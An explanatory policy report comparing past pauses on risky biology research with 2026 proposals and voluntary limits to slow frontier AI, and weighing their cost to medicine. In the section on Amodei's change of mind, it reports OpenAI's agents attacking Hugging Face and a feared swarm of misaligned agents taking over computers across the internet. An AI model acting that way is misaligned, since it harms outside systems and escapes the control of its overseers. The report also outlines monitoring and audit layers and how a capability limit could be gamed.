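In gain-of-function research, some virologists make viruses more dangerous to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2012, two groups caused an outcry by altering the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers then stopped work on H5N1 for a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

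Safety lapses at US government laboratories led to a broader limit. On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, as NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) records. Scientists could still test natural strains if they did not expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. An agency head could also exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause did not make any experiment illegal, so a laboratory with private or foreign money could continue the research.

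The funding pause for gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with a framework for reviewing risky proposals. When the pause ended, officials still had not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies it had stopped, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*.

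It is hard to judge how much the pause set back medicine. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, said his team would now propose experiments it had been unable to do. The experiments concerned mutations that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammals' cells. Knowing these mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early. But no drug or vaccine is known to have reached patients late because of the pause, and there is no evidence that the pause prevented an outbreak.

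### The call not to create mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked inside them, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). Antibiotics might not work against it. They asked that nobody make one, given what is now known.

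Their call exempts mirror-image drugs. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking down mirror-image proteins, so drugs made from these proteins could last longer, and unlike bacteria, they cannot reproduce. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that a complete mirror organism would have "no practical benefit". That is a little too strong, since mirror bacteria might one day produce such drugs cheaply. However, chemists can make the molecules without the bacteria.

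Patients have lost almost nothing so far from the call not to create mirror bacteria, because nobody knows how to build one. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) thinks it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. Some of the scientists behind the warning once worked towards mirror life themselves. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

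The warning is still only a request, though Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions. The scope of the request may also become harder to define. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, according to BBC Science Focus. Such enzymes could help chemists make drugs, but a mirror cell would also need them.

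### Deaths blamed on slow drug approval

Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it. The victims of a harmful drug approved by the FDA may appear in the news, but hardly anyone can name the patients who died because the agency took two years too long to approve a good one. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), by critics who want to reduce or abolish these rules, cites a 1985 estimate that delay alone had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

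In a more careful study, summarised in NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, economists examined a 1992 law that let companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return promised to decide on most new drugs within six to ten months. Using sales figures and approval dates, they estimated that drug makers and patients gained between $14 billion and $31 billion from having drugs on the market earlier. At $100,000 per year of life, that is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

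The economists converted money into years of life rather than observing anyone living longer. The money included $7 billion to $11 billion in extra value to drug companies. The patients' share alone would be equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 years of life.

They also estimated that drugs the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew took at most 56,000 years of life. But they relied on voluntary reports of side effects from patients, doctors and companies, and most side effects go unreported. For Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. A study comparing Californians taking Vioxx with people taking similar painkillers implies between 38,720 and 61,600 deaths nationwide. If each victim lost 16.2 years, as the economists assumed, Vioxx alone took at least 627,000 years of life, more than twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster approval.

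An FDA official dismissed the higher death toll because it came from a model full of assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx. Such estimates are very uncertain. Even with complete sales records and known approval dates, economists cannot agree whether approving drugs a few months sooner did more good than harm. Estimates of how many deaths a pause in AI would cause are based on far less data.

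### How far AI resembles these cases

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on the points most likely to affect whether a limit works.

| Case | Who holds the technology | Money at stake | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can a limit separate danger from benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly universities and public institutes | Little at first | Seldom, until someone publishes | Largely, by using weakened bacteria |
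| Gain-of-function research | Mostly scientists with public grants | Little | In funded projects, but less so elsewhere | Partly |
| Mirror life | Mostly universities | Little, except in mirror-image drugs | Seldom | Largely, so far |
| New drugs | Companies | Billions of dollars | Usually, because the product is on sale | Only by testing each drug |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Sales and large data centres are visible, but internal use is not | Hardly at all within one general model |

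Judging by Fredrickson's list, only about half a dozen of the scientists at Asilomar came from companies or company research institutes. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the patent on the basic technique later earned about $255 million for two universities and its inventors. It suggests that the meeting probably couldn't be repeated now that nearly everyone in the field has money at stake. Berg thought the model would work badly where economic self-interest was strong. By that standard, AI is a very poor candidate for a voluntary pause, since Anthropic alone is worth nearly 4,000 times what the patent earned, based on Fortune's valuation.

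But drug companies also have billions at stake, and they still wait for approval because selling an unapproved drug is illegal. Money therefore makes a voluntary pause much less likely to hold, but it doesn't make a legal limit impossible. It also gives companies a reason to lobby against such a limit.

Breaches can go unnoticed even when the rules are clear and the scientists work at a public university. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a carrier (a loop of DNA) that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. When they realised their mistake, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. Cook-Deegan says the replacement was technically inferior and less safe. The laboratory's directors announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. The Harvard Crimson's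 *DNA Violations* (1977) reported it that October. The incident harmed no one and delayed the work by only a few months.

A drug company has to sell a new medicine openly to make money from it, so the FDA has an obvious place to check. But an AI company can profit from a model that only its own staff use. Even the company may be slow to notice a breach, as OpenAI was after the attack on Hugging Face. Frontier AI is easier to watch than biology in one respect, because few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* says that the materials and skills for mirror life are spread around the world.

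The main difference between AI and the biology cases is that AI's dangers are harder to separate from its benefits. Geneticists could study the same gene in a weakened bacterium, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a mirror cell. A government could similarly exempt specialised medical AI from limits, but it cannot easily separate a frontier model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. The closest parallel in biology is gain-of-function research, because finding out which mutations let a virus spread can require creating such a virus. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would be like Brenner's weakened bacteria, useful in the laboratory but unable to act outside it.

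### Which limits stayed narrow and ended on time

The recombinant DNA pause was narrow and short. The scientists who called for it named the experiments they wanted to stop and set a rough date for a meeting to reconsider. They also wanted to get back to work, which helps explain why the pause ended promptly but was also a conflict of interest. In a letter to the Asilomar meeting, a group called Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and asked the meeting to extend the moratorium until the public had a say. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. If AI companies declared a pause and then decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, they would have the same conflict of interest, with far more money involved.

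The gain-of-function pause was narrow too, but it had no fixed end date, and the US government took more than three years to agree on what should replace it. A limit on funding for research on in vitro fertilisation lasted much longer. In the late 1970s, federal rules forbade funding this research unless an ethics board had reviewed it. The board closed in 1980 and the government never replaced it, so there was no federal funding until Congress changed the law in 1993. Private clinics continued the research. Cook-Deegan quotes congressional analysts who found in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing what the clinics did.

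This case gives some support to the worry that a pause on AI could become permanent by neglect. Drug approval suggests a way to reduce that risk. The rules are permanent and cover every new drug, but a company can sell each drug once it passes the tests. The 1992 law added a deadline for the FDA's decision and money for more reviewers. A limit on frontier training could likewise set a deadline and name the people who must judge whether it is safe to resume. But nobody yet knows how to test whether training a superintelligence is safe, whereas the FDA can count how many patients recover.

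These few cases cannot establish a rule, partly because they are the well-known ones. A limit that quietly ended a promising line of research might have left no record of what patients lost. Recombinant DNA research was also mostly academic, had little money behind it and could be made safer with weakened bacteria, all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most. Ending that pause early also looks wise partly because the danger turned out to be small. If a recombinant bacterium had started an epidemic in 1980, people would now say the scientists at Asilomar gave up their caution too soon.

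## Limits proposed and adopted since 2023

Campaigners have asked for a halt to frontier AI since 2023 but have not got one, unlike the biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 and got it almost at once. Most of the limits that AI companies now observe are voluntary. Before 2026, most of the best-known proposals for limits came from outside the leading companies, but in autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI put forward their own.

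### Calls to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. Doctors and scientists would have kept access to GPT-4 and every specialised system. According to a post on the blog *What's Happening Now*, the letter received enormous press coverage but led to "essentially no change in the pace of frontier development".

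Two months later, an international group of doctors and public health experts called in the journal *BMJ Global Health* for a moratorium on self-improving general AI until governments regulate it properly. BMJ Group titled its press release *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, which made the proposal sound much broader. The moratorium would not have stopped work on AI that reads mammograms, as a halt to all AI research would. The group accepted that AI could transform medicine but expected it to damage health too, for example by causing unemployment, which is strongly associated with illness.

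Both proposals would have stopped work before anyone had found a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* instead suggested testing each frontier model for dangerous abilities and pausing only if one failed. That model's developer would stop the related research and notify the other developers, who would stop too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions.

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They accepted that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and their ban would not affect today's medical AI. But they did not name an enforcer or explain how to tell when a model is getting close to superintelligence. Consensus could also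 take a very long time, as it did on carbon dioxide and the climate.

A detailed draft treaty followed in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips to detect violations. The limits would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. The drafters want people to keep using existing AI, but they admit that the treaty would mean giving up some beneficial AI capabilities. They also accept that it would end the American lead in AI, might expose secrets to inspectors and could help authoritarian governments.

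A cap on computing power applies to models based on their size, whatever their purpose. Most programs that analyze medical scans would fall far below it. A very large model trained only on proteins might exceed it, so someone would have to decide whether to exempt that model. This should be easier than writing a medical exemption for a general model, because inspectors could check that the training data contained only biology. They would still have to assess whether the model could design a harmful protein.

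### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models available then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, he considered current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong.

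That is a good objection to using a pause in 2023 for alignment research. It is weaker against other uses, since governments could have spent six months training inspectors or drafting laws without needing a dangerous model to study.

Amodei called for slower progress because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be catastrophic but not existential. He expected the possible damage to grow further if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

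Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He noted that competition law makes some agreements between companies difficult, so these would need government support. In 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help pace AI development, in a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to The AI Daily Brief.

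### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
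- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make this wait much longer.
- An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training is the most far-reaching of these. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) calls the combination of testing and capability thresholds "something close to a license to train". It resembles drug approval, except that the agency could intervene before the product existed.

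The waiting period would hold back medicine much less, because it covers only research on AI itself. A chemist could use a new model on the day of its release. Patients could still lose a little if the wait delayed a better model. Blocking a model altogether could do more harm, since scientists might have no substitute for it.

Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies spend on research into better models. He now prefers capability thresholds, which reward companies for making models safer. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, prefers the cap in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements about which models to block. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards match its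 abilities. A cap on computing power for AI research would also let other chips keep running existing models for biologists.

### What fourteen days would achieve

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic has set a limit on its own research: after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make future models more capable. It also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and says it will wait longer if it is still not satisfied in January.

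Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how little the 14-day waits would achieve. If people lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude, and no progress happens during the waits, they would delay the disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

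Lifland's group estimates a smaller effect, because a company can keep working with its older models during the wait. The group's figures are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the longer wait is high.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
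| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining has even less effect. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the eventual training run uses better methods.

By these estimates, patients also stand to lose little from short delays. Even if AI would prevent every death from the day it could do nearly all white-collar work, a four-week delay would lead to about 4.8 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, that delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.06 percentage points. A five-month delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.3 points. Nobody has shown that either delay would reduce the risk by that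 much, but a ten-year halt would have to reduce it by much more.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measurement

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credited AI with helping to find treatments for disease and called it imperative to keep building smarter systems, but they wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise each limit after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

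OpenAI's principle goes further than the usual worry about misalignment. Developers might have to hold back a well-behaved system that worked out the causes of Alzheimer's disease if no biologist could follow its reasoning.

An agreed limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity alongside other measurements. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better models. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Companies would promise not to train models below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard.

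Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool, but he thinks it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Companies usually measure loss after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore do more reinforcement learning without changing its measured loss, and this might teach the model to design proteins or break into computers.

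Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, doubts that OpenAI means to limit anything. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does leave the important number unspecified, but OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which shows that it will sometimes stop.

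### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

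The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, so they will help write the standards that auditors check them against. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord does not slow AI development or create any legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still be useful, because a limit on dangerous training would need auditors who were already familiar with the companies.

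### What is voluntary and what is law

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves to medicine | What would lift it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | Existing models and specialised systems | Six months or more passing | Companies, or governments if they refused |
| Doctors' moratorium, 2023 | Self-improving general AI | Other medical AI | Proper regulation | Governments |
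| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence | Everything weaker | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above a cap on computing power | Existing uses and smaller models | Ability to build superintelligence safely | Member states |
| Amodei's proposed law, 2026 | New models' role in AI research; models without matching safeguards | New models, unless the agency blocks them | 60 to 90 days, or better safeguards | A government agency |
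| Anthropic's wait, 2026 | New models' role in AI research | All medical uses | 14 days | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | Models beyond an agreed capability | Models within the limit | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing, but it calls for checks | All uses | No end date | Companies and their auditors |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Some uses, and sales of models that do not meet its rules | Research systems, and products that comply | Only a change in the law | The European Commission and national authorities |

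The EU AI Act, the only one of these limits that is law, does not cover AI built and used solely for scientific research, or most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A university that trains a model to look for antibiotics can therefore largely ignore it. Companies that sell the most powerful general models in Europe have to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The research exemption protects science, but it may also apply to a model that a company uses only to develop its successor, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

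In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable a model may be. The White House (2026) has published a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. This was the strictest American action. The department cited national security concerns without defining them. The government can therefore already restrict a frontier model within days, though nobody has tested whether it could use that power to slow AI research inside a company.

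A company can drop a voluntary limit at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its promise never to train a model without guaranteed safety measures, according to *What's Happening Now*. Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone. The 14-day wait could be dropped for the same reason.

### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but would not let him set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and that the government would be making rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in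 November.

A proposal made out of self-interest is not necessarily a bad one. A leading company gains if everyone slows down and keeps the same rank, but capability thresholds would stop the leader first and give the others time to catch up. A rule that only required expensive audits would favour large companies much more clearly, because start-ups have less money to pay for them.

Karpf's most practical objection is that embedded evaluators lack the power of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, who are backed by law and the threat of heavy fines. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk may also hope to join them, and so be reluctant to offend them. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed.

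The first assessments give him some support, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions and to disclose how much these relied on the missing evidence, a warning that Arthur Andersen did not give Enron's investors.

Karpf complained about enforcement in September, before Amodei proposed an agency with the power to stop a training run. Such an agency would address much of his complaint if Congress creates it and the companies do not end up choosing its staff. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposal, since Parekh found no government role or means of enforcement in it.

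### Rivals who carry on

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise the White House on AI, objects that regulation would help China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his warning that a testing agency would "create long queues" and handicap the United States against a country that would not adopt the same rules. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, famous for its queues.)

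If Sacks is right about China, a slowdown in the United States alone can last only as long as the American lead. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and Amodei wants to protect it with tighter controls on chip exports. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has opposed them all year. A 14-day or 90-day wait is probably shorter than the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead could last, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

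He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan might give up part of the lead for nothing, but Sacks has not shown that China would refuse a mutual pause, which is a very different offer from the United States stopping alone. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small start that falls far short of allowing each other's inspectors into data centres.

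Rivalry between American companies is easier to deal with, because one law can bind them all. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), says laboratories earn their best margins in the few months before competitors catch up with a new model, so every week of delay hurts. If that lead lasted four months, a company that waited four weeks alone would lose almost a quarter of it, but it might lose very little if its competitors had to wait too. This may be why Amodei asks for a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait but has adopted a wait of only 14 days himself.

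### Measures that may be too weak

Häggström finds that gap indefensible. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

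The disagreement is mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness increases the risks but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. He calls even the best safety standards that Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate". A few months might be enough if safety mainly requires care and a little more time, but almost certainly not if it requires a scientific discovery that nobody has yet made.

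Small steps may still lead to larger ones. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may get longer, and Lifland, who wants far more, sees value in practising. But a company could get credit for slowing down while its models improve almost as fast as before.

### Whether any limit has delayed a medical use

No drug, device or clinical trial is known to have reached patients late because of a limit meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Most of the limits could not have had that effect yet. The bans remain proposals, the Accord restricts no medical use, and the EU's stricter duties for AI in medical devices have not begun to apply. Anthropic began delaying pretraining only a few days ago. If that delay or OpenAI's September pause does hold back a new drug, patients will not notice until the 2030s.

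Restrictions on access have already interrupted research. Anthropic's biology filters and the Commerce Department's order both limited scientists' use of Fable 5, though neither was meant to prevent loss of control. Laboratories could go back to older models, so the interruption may have delayed their work only slightly, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Governments could also make up for some of the lost time by approving drugs faster. In June 2026, the month of the Commerce order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for faster political responses to AI. According to a summary on BestHub, he wants drug regulators to accept new kinds of evidence, such as AI predictions of toxicity and measurements that change before a patient's health does. If such reforms shortened the approval of a typical drug by even six months, patients would gain more time than Lifland expects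 them to lose from a 90-day wait.

The harm from access limits would be much easier to judge if Anthropic published how many biomedical groups have applied for its less restricted models, how long they waited and how many it turned away.
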